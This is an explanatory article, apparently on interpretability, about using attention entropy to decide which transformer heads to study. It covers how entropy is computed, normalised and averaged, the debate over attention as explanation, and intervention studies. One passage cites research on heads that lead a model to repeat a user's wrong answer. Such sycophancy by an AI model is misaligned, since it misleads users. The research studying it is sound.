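# Attention entropy as a guide to which attention heads matter

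## What an attention head does and what it means for one to matter

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, that move information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention over a text. A head with low entropy concentrates on a few tokens, and a head with high entropy draws on many. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks, often use attention entropy to decide which heads to examine first when they want to know how a model produces some behaviour.

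Researchers need such a guide because models have so many heads. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 144, and the largest models have thousands. The direct way to find out whether a head matters is to disable it and measure what changes, which takes at least one run of the model per head on every test input. This is often practical for single heads. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), an analysis of a transformer that used the names in its inputs as a shortcut, includes a sweep over all 448 of the model's heads. But one head can compensate when another is disabled, so testing heads one at a time can miss some that matter, and 448 heads make 100,128 pairs. Attention patterns are already computed in any ordinary run of the model, and they are easy to plot.

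### Inside one head

A transformer keeps a running vector at every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token, and every layer adds its output to the vector. Attention layers, each with several heads that work in parallel, alternate with MLP layers, which process each position separately. At the end, the model converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for each token that might come next.

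Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. A single head then does the following.

1. It multiplies each vector by two learned matrices to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and a key, $k_i = W_K x_i$. The score $s_{ij}$ of position $j$ for the reading position $i$ is the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key.
2. A softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into weights, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$, which are positive and sum to one. The matrix of these weights, with one row per reading position, is the attention pattern. In models that write text from left to right, row $i$ covers only the positions up to $i$.
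3. A third matrix gives every position a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and the head averages the value vectors with the weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. The output projection $W_O$ maps the average back to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result, $W_O r_i$, to the stream at position $i$.

Textbooks usually describe a layer as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the output is exactly the same if the matrix is cut into one block per head, each head's result is multiplied by its own block, and the products are added. Each head therefore adds its own term to the stream, and a researcher can remove or replace that term while leaving the other heads in the layer alone.

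Suppose the scores in a row are 4, 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the head reads almost entirely from the first position. Three equal scores would give each position a weight of one third. Attention entropy, the Shannon entropy of a row of weights, is low in the first case and as high as it can be in the second.

Steps 1 and 2 determine where the head attends, and they use only $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the QK side of the head. What the head then writes depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$, the OV side. To show that the two sides can be studied separately, Elhage and colleagues describe running a model twice. The first run records every attention pattern. The second run reuses those patterns instead of computing new ones, which makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens in a model without MLP layers.

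Entropy is computed from the attention pattern alone, so two heads with the same inputs and the same QK side have the same entropy even if one writes a large vector and the other writes zeros. Within a single head, the attention weights can also be a poor guide to how much each token contributes. If the value vector at the first position in the example has length 0.1 and the one at the second has length 10, the first contributes a vector of length 0.094 and the second one of length 0.47. The second token therefore contributes five times as much as the first, with under 5% of the attention compared with over 93%. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues plot value-weighted patterns, which multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at its source. They found this correction especially useful because heads with nothing to match often attend by default to a token whose value vector is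 small.

### Circuits and causal importance

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with their connections, that accounts for a given behaviour. It need not be the smallest such subset, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically don't claim it is.

Elhage and colleagues found a simple example in two-layer models. When token A appears again in a text, an induction head in the second layer attends to the token B that followed A earlier and raises the probability of B as the next token. It can find B only because a first-layer head has already copied information about each token to the next position, where the induction head uses it in its keys. The first-layer head's attention pattern shows that it attends one token back, but not that a later head depends on it to choose where to attend.

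What does it mean, then, for a component to be important? Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give a definition that covers most of current practice. It starts from a distribution of prompt pairs, each with a clean prompt $x$ on which the behaviour occurs and a reference prompt $x'$. A metric $\mathcal{L}$ reduces the logits to one number, for instance the difference in log probability between the right answer and a wrong one. The contribution of component $n$ to model $\mathcal{M}$ is

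$$c(n) = \left|\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x'))) - \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x)) \,\big] \right|,$$

which is the average change in the metric, sign ignored, when the component takes the value it would have had on the reference prompt. Causal importance in this sense is always relative to a task, a metric, an input distribution and an intervention.

Researchers often use three interventions to measure how much a head matters. Ablation replaces a head's output with zero, its average output, or its output on another input, and measures how the model's output changes. The choice of replacement affects the result. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in the model's output. Attribution patching approximates activation patching for all components at once by multiplying the difference between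 each component's two activations by the gradient of the metric used to score the output.

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt but takes the activation at one layer and position from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift.

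Attribution patching weakens the argument for using entropy to save compute. Kramár and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair to score every component, whereas activation patching needs a forward pass for each component. Entropy takes even less compute and requires neither a metric nor paired prompts, but a researcher who has both can get a causal estimate with little more compute. That estimate can be less reliable for sharp heads, those with low entropy. When one weight in a row is close to one, the softmax is nearly flat and the gradient through it nearly vanishes. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching then overlooks many queries and keys that matter, and they correct for this by recomputing the softmax.

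Which heads matter depends on the inputs being compared. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that, for the Colosseum prompt, patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the components that track the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. A head could be essential in one experiment and have no effect in the other. The metric and the method of corrupting the prompt can also change the result, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

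How much a head matters depends on the task and the model. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) tested the effect of keeping only the best head in a single layer. In BERT, accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another changed by less than one percentage point, whichever layer was cut. Most layers of a translation model could also be cut to one head with little loss, but doing this to the sixth layer's attention from the output to the source sentence lowered BLEU, a 100-point score for translation quality, by 18.89 points. A head's importance can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed a model of 14 million parameters through training and found that ablating one head hurt the model's handling of ambiguous words early on, while ablating the neighbouring head in the same layer hurt it later.

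Whether a head appears to matter can depend on which other heads the intervention leaves active. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small model with several induction heads, one of them stronger than the rest. The model reached about 98% accuracy with that head removed, and about the same with that head kept and every other head in the layer removed. The head was therefore sufficient for that accuracy but not necessary. Larger sets of heads behave similarly. In *Deneb-Vritra*, ablating any single head lowered accuracy on the original inputs by at most 2.5 points, yet ablating the 80 highest-ranked heads together brought accuracy down to 41.9%.

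### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before researchers tested heads in this way, they argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In the late 2010s it was common to highlight the words with the highest attention weights and present them as the reasons for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice, mostly on BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text in both directions) with an attention layer on top. They argued that if the weights explained the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction.

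Jain and Wallace found weak support for the ideas that attention weights match other measures of a word's importance and that very different weights would change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a recurrent network's attention and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On a task of sorting newsgroup posts, it was about 0.1. For a simpler model that processes each word without its context, it was about 0.65 on both tasks. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every position, so the weight on a position no longer shows how much the model relies on the word there. They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction nearly unchanged, and they often found some. In one negative review, the emphasis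 moved from "waste" to "was" and the predicted score stayed at 0.01.

One of their results relates closely to entropy. They shuffled the attention weights at random and compared the effect on predictions with how peaked the original weights had been. Many predictions hardly changed, even where a single word had held most of the attention. Shuffling did change the output in some cases, such as medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words determine the prediction.

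Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a narrower test on document classifiers. They set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked how the output changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, which is evidence that attention weights reflect importance. But in 84 to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed their main model's decision. Ranking the weights by gradient instead of by size often found a smaller set whose removal would flip the decision. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

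Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model computes its attention weights with trained parameters, so weights that an outsider picks for one text at a time show nothing about what a trained model would do. They added that an explanation can be good without being the only one. Some of the test cases were also poor. On a news dataset, a model with uniform attention scored 0.960 and one with learned attention scored 0.964, so there was little for attention to explain.

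Wiegreffe and Pinter then successfully trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. They concede that this should make people cautious about looking for the one true explanation of a prediction in the weights. But when used to guide a simple classifier that sees words without context, the substitute weights gave a score of 0.700 on film reviews, against 0.905 for the original weights. There was no difference on one of the four datasets, which was about anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, or a faithful one, which describes what the model did. A claim about a circuit needs a faithful explanation, and on that point their concession is consistent with the experiments of Jain and Wallace, despite the papers' opposing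 titles.

Work on transformers moved towards intervention, a shift reviewed by Kadem and Zheng (2026) in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. In 2019, Voita, Talbot and colleagues reported in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* that removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. Viewing attention patterns is still useful for forming hypotheses, but researchers remain cautious about relying on them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use a word after being told not to, found that the share of attention on the forbidden word was almost the same when the model failed (0.011) as when it succeeded (0.012). It describes attention weights as a routing signal and warns against treating them as direct evidence that a model uses the information.

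The 2019 papers examined which tokens matter to a prediction. Ranking heads by entropy is meant to show which heads matter to a behaviour, and the answers can differ. A head may attend to exactly the right token while later layers make no use of its output, and a diffuse head may average over a whole passage and supply information the model needs. Transformers also have many heads in many layers, while the recurrent models had one or two layers of attention, so the earlier results, whether favourable or unfavourable to attention, do not carry over. Only interventions on heads can measure how often a sharp head is unused.

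## Computing attention entropy

The attention entropy of position $i$ is the Shannon entropy of its row in the attention pattern,

$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \ln A_{ij},$$

where a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. If one token holds all the attention, $H_i$ is 0. If $n$ tokens share it equally, $H_i$ is $\ln n$, the largest value that $n$ weights can give. Natural logarithms give the entropy in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with 1.44 bits to the nat. The unit has no effect on a ranking, but a cutoff in bits is wrong for values in nats.

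$e^{H_i}$ is easier to interpret than $H_i$. It is the effective number of attended tokens, meaning the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. A row with one weight of 0.9 and four of 0.025 has an entropy of about 0.46 nats and an effective count of about 1.6. A uniform row over five tokens has an entropy of 1.61 nats and a count of 5. The row in the earlier example, with scores of 4, 1 and 0, has an entropy of 0.27 nats and a count of 1.3.

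The formula needs positive weights that sum to one. A softmax guarantees this, but some experimental designs produce negative weights. *Integral Transformer* (2025) therefore normalises the weights of two such designs before computing their entropy.

Most language models now compute attention in fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which process the attention pattern in small blocks and return only the head's output. To get entropies, a researcher must switch to a slower implementation that returns the pattern, or save the queries and keys and recompute the rows with the model's own scaling, position encoding and mask. Keeping every pattern can also take too much memory. For a text of 4,096 tokens, one head's pattern has 16.8 million entries, so storing the patterns of 1,024 heads at 16 bits per entry would take about 34 gigabytes. It is simpler to compute each layer's entropies and discard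 its patterns before running the next layer.

### Short rows and long rows

In models that write text from left to right, a causal mask restricts row $i$ to the first $i$ positions, so its entropy cannot exceed $\ln i$. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all four tokens available at position 4, and over 20 of the 1,000 available at position 1,000. The entropies are 1.39 and 3.00 nats, so the row for position 4 looks more focused even though it is as spread out as it can be. Dividing each entropy by its maximum gives 1 and 0.43, which correctly shows that the row for position 1,000 is more focused. The row for position 1 has only one weight, so its entropy and its maximum are both 0. The ratio is therefore undefined, and the row should be left out of the average.

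Normalizing entropy can reverse the order of two heads. Suppose head A attends equally to three tokens at position 4 and to ten at position 1,000, while head B attends to one token at position 4 and equally to 40 at position 1,000. Head A has the lower mean entropy, 1.70 nats against 1.84. If each row's entropy is divided by its maximum possible value, head B has the lower mean, 0.27 against 0.56.

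Datasets can also differ in how many items a head can attend to. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, study a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Each head attends over 4 blocks of features on one of their datasets and 35 on the other. The largest possible entropy is about 2.6 times as high on the second, so they divide each entropy by the maximum for its dataset before comparing the two.

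Normalised entropy is also biased, because it falls with position even when a head reads from the same number of tokens. A head that always divides its attention equally between two tokens has an effective count of 2 at every position, but its normalised entropy is 0.5 at position 4 and 0.10 at position 1,000. Raw entropy is better for measuring how many tokens a head reads from, and normalised entropy is better for measuring how selective the head is among the tokens available.

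Length can also force the entropy itself upwards, as *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves. For weights that come from a softmax, the formula becomes

$$H_i = \ln \sum_j e^{s_{ij}} - \sum_j A_{ij}\, s_{ij}.$$

If all $n$ scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the first term is at least $\ln n - B$ and the second is at most $B$, so the entropy is at least $\ln n - 2B$. With $B = 2$, the effective count is at least 18 for 1,000 tokens and at least 183 for 10,000. A head can therefore stay sharp as texts get longer only if the range of its scores widens.

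High attention entropy on texts longer than those in training may mean that the model is failing, not that its heads are normally diffuse. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested it on longer ones. Average attention entropy began to rise at about the same length as the model's prediction error.

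Some researchers avoid unequal rows by computing entropy over the same tokens for every position. One variant in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) keeps only the first 256 visible positions and rescales their weights to sum to one. In *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) use the first 64 tokens and include only rows where all 64 are visible. This removes the effect of the mask but discards much of the attention, since their window held only 48 to 71% of it, depending on the model. They also show that dropping a sink token, which receives heavy attention regardless of its meaning, can reverse which of two rows has the lower entropy.

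### Averaging over positions, inputs and layers

Ranking heads requires one number per head, usually the mean of $H_i$ over positions and inputs. This mean can hide a head whose attention is sharp only where the behaviour occurs. For example, if a head attends to a single token from the last position of a 100-token prompt and attends diffusely from every other position, the last position counts for only 1% of the weight in that prompt's average.

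*Integral Transformer* instead uses only the last token's row, because that token can attend to the most others. This suits predicting the next word, but it can miss heads that act at earlier positions. For example, the first-layer head that gives an induction head information about preceding tokens has to act at the position the induction head will later attend to. A researcher who doesn't know where in the text a behaviour takes place can compute both averages and check whether the ranking of heads changes.

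The choice of inputs also matters. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots each head's entropy against position and finds that the curves differ between heads and between contexts. Some heads stay below about $10^{-5}$ throughout, so they would look sharp on almost any sample. For the others, entropy on general web text may be a poor guide to entropy on the prompts that produce the behaviour being studied, so it is safer to measure entropy on those prompts.

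Gupta and colleagues warn against averaging the attention patterns of several inputs before computing entropy. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. Suppose a head attends fully to a person's name, which is at position 3 in one prompt and position 7 in another. Both rows have an entropy of 0, but the averaged row has two weights of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69.

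Averaging over heads causes the same problem. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the patterns of all heads in a layer before computing entropy, so it gets one score per layer, which cannot rank the heads within it. A layer would also look diffuse if its heads were all sharp but attended to different tokens from one another.

Averaging effective counts instead of entropies can also change a ranking. A head with counts of 1 and 100 in two rows has a mean entropy of 2.30 nats, equivalent to a count of 10, but a mean count of 50.5. A head with a count of 20 in both rows is more diffuse than the first by mean entropy but sharper by mean count. Mean entropy is the usual choice and gives less weight to occasional very diffuse rows.

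Finally, a researcher must decide whether to rank all heads together or within their layers. If entropy varies with depth, most of the sharpest heads in a single ranking will come from one part of the model. Wang and colleagues found that heads are generally more dispersed in lower layers and more concentrated in higher ones, with exceptions, but *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes early layers as more focused. The trend probably depends on the model, so it helps to plot entropy by layer before choosing.

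In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied six scores, including mean row entropy, to the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They used each score both as a raw value and divided by its layer's average, and set each cutoff to select about 10% of heads. They measured the overlap between each pair of selected sets as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either. No pair exceeded 0.58, so raw entropy and layer-relative entropy selected noticeably different heads. Ranking within layers also has a drawback, because taking the same number of heads from every layer will include some that are only slightly sharper than their neighbours.

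Rescaling the entropies of all heads together does not change how the heads rank by entropy. In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) map the lowest entropy in the model to 0 and the highest to 1 to combine entropy with a gradient-based score. However, this scaling affects the combined ranking, because one head with an extreme entropy compresses the differences between all the others.

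### Mean row entropy and the entropy of the mean row

Averaging the rows before computing entropy gives the wrong value for sharpness, but it is useful for another purpose. For four positions that attend to the same four tokens, the table compares the mean of their row entropies with the entropy of their mean row, in nats ($\ln 4 \approx 1.39$).

| What the four readers do | Mean row entropy | Entropy of the mean row | Gap |
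|---|---|---|---|
| Each attends fully to a different token | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| All attend fully to the same token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each attends equally to all four tokens | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

The gap can separate the first two heads, but mean row entropy cannot. The gap is large when the attended token depends on the query position, and zero when every query position has the same row. For example, it would be large for a head that always attends one token back and zero for a head that always attends to the first token.

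The gap is the mutual information between the reading position and the attended position when every reading position counts equally:

$$I = H(\bar{A}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H_i, \qquad \bar{A}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_{ij}.$$

*Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) computes this mutual information for each head and image in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. It uses the value as an indicator of local attention, where patches attend mainly to nearby patches. *UNIP* (2025) uses a version that runs from 0, when all rows are identical, to 1, when each patch attends only to itself. A high value does not establish that attention is local, because the mutual information would be just as high if every patch attended to a different patch on the far side of the image.

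A causal mask also contributes to the gap. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available at each position in a four-token text, its mean row entropy is 0.79 and the entropy of its mean row is 1.15. The gap is 0.35 even though the head has no preference among those tokens. Papamichalis and Ruane remove this artefact by using a fixed set of tokens that every query token can attend to.

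### Related scores

Mean maximum weight is the largest weight in each row, averaged over rows. It is simple to interpret but does not reflect how the head divides the rest of its attention. A row with two weights of 0.5 and a row with one weight of 0.5 and fifty of 0.01 have the same maximum, but their effective counts are 2 and about 14.

Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use it to find heads that focus on particular sentences in a model's written reasoning. For each head, they average the attention weights between tokens into a sentence-by-sentence matrix. They then compute the average attention each sentence receives from later sentences at least four away, and take the kurtosis of those averages. A head's score is its mean kurtosis over 20 reasoning traces on ten mathematics problems. Scores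 from one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with scores from the other half, so a head's score is fairly stable across problems.

Kurtosis in this form is closer to the entropy of the mean row than to mean row entropy, because it is high only when many sentences attend mostly to the same few sentences. If a head always attended ten sentences back, each row would have low entropy, but nearly every sentence would receive the same attention, so the head's kurtosis would be low. Kurtosis and row entropy can therefore produce quite different lists of "focused" heads.

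The prefix-matching score tests for one specific attention pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) introduced it to find induction heads, using a random sequence of tokens repeated four times. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) repeats the sequence twice and averages the attention from each token to the token that followed its previous occurrence, which is where an induction head should attend. A head that attends only to the previous token has very low entropy but a prefix-matching score near zero, so the score is more informative than entropy when the researcher already knows which pattern to look for.

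Entropy also doesn't measure how far away a head attends. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) measures average attention distance separately, because a head can spread its attention over many patches that are all nearby.

Some papers use "entropy" to describe a property of heads other than attention entropy. In *Where CoT Reasoning Commits*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trace the logits for the answer options at individual heads while a model reasons step by step. Their "Steadfast Heads" have low entropy over the answer options, so they clearly favour one answer, while their "Wavering Heads" have high entropy. They report that fine-tuning only 30 Wavering Heads recovered over 98% of the performance of fine-tuning the whole model. This finding concerns heads with no settled answer and does not show that heads with diffuse attention are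 good targets for fine-tuning. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on proteins, uses both attention entropy and the entropy of the vocabulary distribution that a head's output produces. It therefore helps to check which distribution a paper means before comparing its results with others.

### Why the pattern cannot settle importance

Researchers have used low attention entropy to support opposite conclusions. Choi and colleagues treat it as a reason to keep a head when choosing which heads to remove from a model, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues treat it as a sign that a head may be inactive.

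The score can't distinguish between these interpretations because it doesn't depend on the OV side of the head. If a researcher sets one head's $W_V$ or $W_O$ to zero in a trained model, ablating that head has no further effect, but its attention pattern and entropy on the same text stay the same. Only patterns in later layers may change, since those layers no longer receive the head's output.

If the head mattered in the original model, it has the same pattern in both models but different causal importance. No formula that uses only the pattern can measure its importance correctly in both. The same argument applies to normalised entropy, maximum weight, kurtosis, prefix matching and the gap between the two entropies. Scores that include the lengths of the value vectors recover some of the missing information.

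*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies heads that carry a user's stated opinion, which can lead the model to repeat the user's wrong answer. It ablates such a head by zeroing its OV contribution to the residual stream, which leaves the head's own attention pattern intact.

Training shapes both sides of a head, so sharp heads could still matter more often than diffuse ones. Whether they do is an empirical question, and even heads with the same entropy can differ widely in how much they matter. In the first layer of the model that Gupta and colleagues studied, two heads had the same normalised entropy of 0.22 when the task was to compute $a \cdot b + c$. Ablating one shifted the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head in the model on that task. Ablating the other had almost no effect.

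## Choosing heads by how sharply they attend

There are reasons to expect sharp heads to matter more often than diffuse ones, although attention entropy cannot settle whether a head matters. A head that moves one piece of information, such as a person's name, has to pick out the position that holds it. To put a weight of 0.9 on one of 1,000 visible tokens, it must score that token about 9.1 higher than the others, assuming the others have equal scores. Training starts from small random weights, which give scores close to zero and nearly uniform attention, so a sharp head has usually learned queries and keys that separate some tokens from others.

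Because entropy needs no metric or paired prompts, it is also available before a researcher knows what to look for.

Neither point shows that the model uses a sharp head's output, and how much this matters depends on why the heads are being chosen. Someone exploring a model loses only time if a sharp head turns out to be unimportant. Someone pruning a model (removing heads to make it smaller or faster) needs a ranking that keeps overall accuracy high, and can tolerate a few mistakes. A claim that a head belongs to a circuit is about one head and one behaviour, so showing that sharp heads matter more on average isn't enough to support it.

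### From a metric to a list of heads

Exploration requires the least of the metric, which is used only to choose a head to study. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, for browsing attention heads. The tool shows a model's heads on a scatter plot, using metrics the user chooses for the axes. Heads at the extremes of a metric often do something interpretable, so the user picks one and looks at the texts on which it attends most strongly. The user can then trace which features of the tokens account for the head's attention and output. Conclusions about what the head does rest on these later steps.

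Those steps can change the description of a head considerably. Earlier work had found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that the same head also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. They warn that a head's behaviour across all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. A researcher who selects a head on one set of prompts should therefore limit the description of its role to similar prompts.

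A metric can also miss heads that do nearly the same thing as the ones it finds. The induction score in HeadVis is the prefix-matching score computed on ordinary text, so it detects only exact repeats. It misses a head in Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which is the same operation with a rhyme in place of an exact match.

To do more than browse heads, a researcher has to choose a score, a set of inputs and how many heads to select. The score can measure attention to a known token instead of how sharply a head attends overall. *Start Making Sense(s)*, for example, measures attention from an ambiguous word to the word that reveals its meaning.

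*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind on Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long stretch of written reasoning. The prompt turns reasoning off by ending with four tokens that open and close an empty reasoning block. The score is the total attention a head gives those four tokens, averaged over response positions.

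A head can score highly on such a measure without attending sharply. In the largest of the three models, one head that turned out to matter gives the block 25.2% of its attention. The other 74.8% could go to a single token or to hundreds, so the head's entropy could be low or high. The success of a targeted score is therefore only indirect evidence that ranking heads by entropy works.

The number of heads selected often varies even within one study. Bogdan and colleagues use the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis to describe which sentences attract attention, the top 32 in a case study, and up to 512 in an ablation experiment. A finding about the top 16 may not hold for the other 496 heads in the largest ablation.

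The table compares the selection procedures of four studies that tested their choices by intervention.

| Study | Score | Inputs for the score | Heads selected | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | Kurtosis of the attention that sentences receive | 20 reasoning traces on ten maths problems | 128, 256 or 512 of 1,920 | Other heads from the same layers |
| *Start Making Sense(s)*, smaller model | Attention to the revealing word, and whether it rose with performance in training | Sentences with ambiguous nouns | 2 of 24 | The other two heads in the layer |
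| *Start Making Sense(s)*, larger model | Average of five standardised measures of attention to the revealing word | The same sentences and altered versions | 6 of 384 | A lower-scoring head from the same layer for each |
| Zhu and colleagues | Attention to the empty reasoning block | Responses to 90 competition maths problems | Top 5% or 1% | Random heads, averaged over five draws |
| Choi and colleagues | Gradient-based importance combined with low entropy | 32 examples | All but the lowest 10, 30 or 50% in BERT | Random pruning and other pruning scores |

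### Removing receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads". They studied a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. In its written reasoning, receiver heads attend most to sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to sentences that carry out calculations.

Bogdan and colleagues also estimated each sentence's effect by replacing it with a different one, letting the model continue, and checking which later sentences still appeared. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have larger effects, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.22. The receiver heads' attention pattern is also partly shared across the whole model. Sentence scores from pairs of the top 16 heads correlated at 0.60 on average, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. They acknowledge that a sentence's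 position in the reasoning confounds the results.

To test whether the model depends on receiver heads, they chose 32 maths problems that the intact model solved 10 to 90% of the time. They ran the model 16 times on each problem with the highest-kurtosis heads ablated. In the control runs, they ablated the same number of other heads from each layer. Receiver heads are more common in this model's late layers, so without this matching, any difference might be due to which layers the ablated heads were in rather than how those heads attend.

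The intact model answered correctly 64.1% of the time. Ablating 128 receiver heads or 128 control heads made no significant difference. With 256 heads ablated, accuracy was 48.8% for receiver heads and 52.7% for the controls, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost entirely. With 512 ablated, accuracy fell to 27.7% for receiver heads and 37.3% for the controls (p = 0.02). Excluding responses that ran past the length limit without giving an answer left the gap about the same.

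The result at 512 heads is evidence that heads with high kurtosis matter more on average. But ablating the control heads lowered the score by 26.8 points, and ablating receiver heads instead lowered it by another 9.6, so nearly three quarters of the drop occurred without selecting for kurtosis. The ablated set also contained more than a quarter of the model's heads, so the experiment can't show which of the ablated heads were responsible.

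The controls were also imperfectly matched. In some late layers, more than half the heads were in the top 512, which left too few others to serve as controls. Bogdan and colleagues used the lowest-kurtosis heads in those layers, including some that were also in the receiver set. This overlap probably reduced the measured difference.

In an informal follow-up on a single problem, planning sentences became more important to the final answer after 20 receiver heads were ablated. If receiver heads are the main route by which plans influence later reasoning, ablating them should make those sentences less important. But the experiment used only 12 rollouts and one random set of heads for comparison, so it is weak evidence.

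Kurtosis is useful for exploring this model because it helps identify heads that consistently attend more to certain sentences. It does not support the claim that a particular receiver head belongs to a reasoning circuit, which would require measuring a specific behaviour and showing that the individual head affects it.

### Heads that attend to a known token

*Start Making Sense(s)* comes closer to testing individual heads. It uses phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", where the first word shows which meaning of "lamb" applies. The researchers measured the distance between a model's internal vectors for the ambiguous word in pairs of sentences, then tested how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. By the end of training, the distances explained 15% of the variance in the ratings for a model with 14 million parameters and 52%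 for one with 410 million.

In the smaller model, the researchers looked for heads whose attention to the revealing word rose along with performance over 154 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They found two strong candidates, both in the third layer. By the end of training, one gave the revealing word an average weight of 0.76.

That weight is less informative than it looks, because the revealing word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that simply attends one token back would also score highly. When the researchers inserted words to make phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb", the head with the weight of 0.76 attended mainly to "of", while the other candidate still attended to "friendly". When a verb revealed the meaning, as in "He swung the bat", the heads that attended to the verb were mostly in the sixth layer. Changing the inputs this way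 takes little effort and can correct the description of a head before any ablation.

The researchers then disabled the heads' learned token selection by setting $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero or resetting them to their values at the first step of training. Both changes leave the OV side intact, so each head still writes to the residual stream, but its learned attention pattern no longer determines which tokens it reads from. This tests the QK side more directly than removing the head's whole output.

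In the smaller model, zeroing these weights in the candidate heads lowered the variance explained by about 3 percentage points more than zeroing them in the layer's other two heads, a difference of about a fifth of the intact model's score. When the weights were instead reset to their values at the first step, the difference was about 5 points, or a third of the score. These figures are averages over training. Because the heads compared are in the same layer, it is unlikely that just any change to the layer would have done the same damage.

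For the larger model, the researchers selected six heads using a combined score that included the altered sentences. Several heads in this model attended to the revealing word even when other words separated it from the noun, or when it was a different part of speech. Their attention patterns fitted a general disambiguation head much better than those in the smaller model. Yet averaged over layers, disabling the selected heads reduced the explained variance by only about 0.1 percentage points more than disabling the controls. In the best-performing layer, there was no detectable difference.

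The researchers suggest that the larger model's heads overlap in function, since it has 16 times as many. The selection method may also have contributed, because a head that attends to the right word in many kinds of sentence may not matter most in the original sentences. Either way, a convincing attention pattern was not enough to predict a large effect.

Zhu and colleagues found much larger effects while studying why Qwen3 models improve at maths after reinforcement learning with reasoning turned off. They argue that much of the gain comes from reactivating the reasoning the models already do when it is turned on. The prompts for the two modes differ only by an empty block, and information from that block can reach the response only through attention.

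They therefore stopped selected heads from attending from the response to the block's four tokens, and rescaled the remaining attention weights. They measured how far this moved the original model's next-token predictions towards its predictions with reasoning turned on, on a scale from 0% (no change) to 100% (a complete match).

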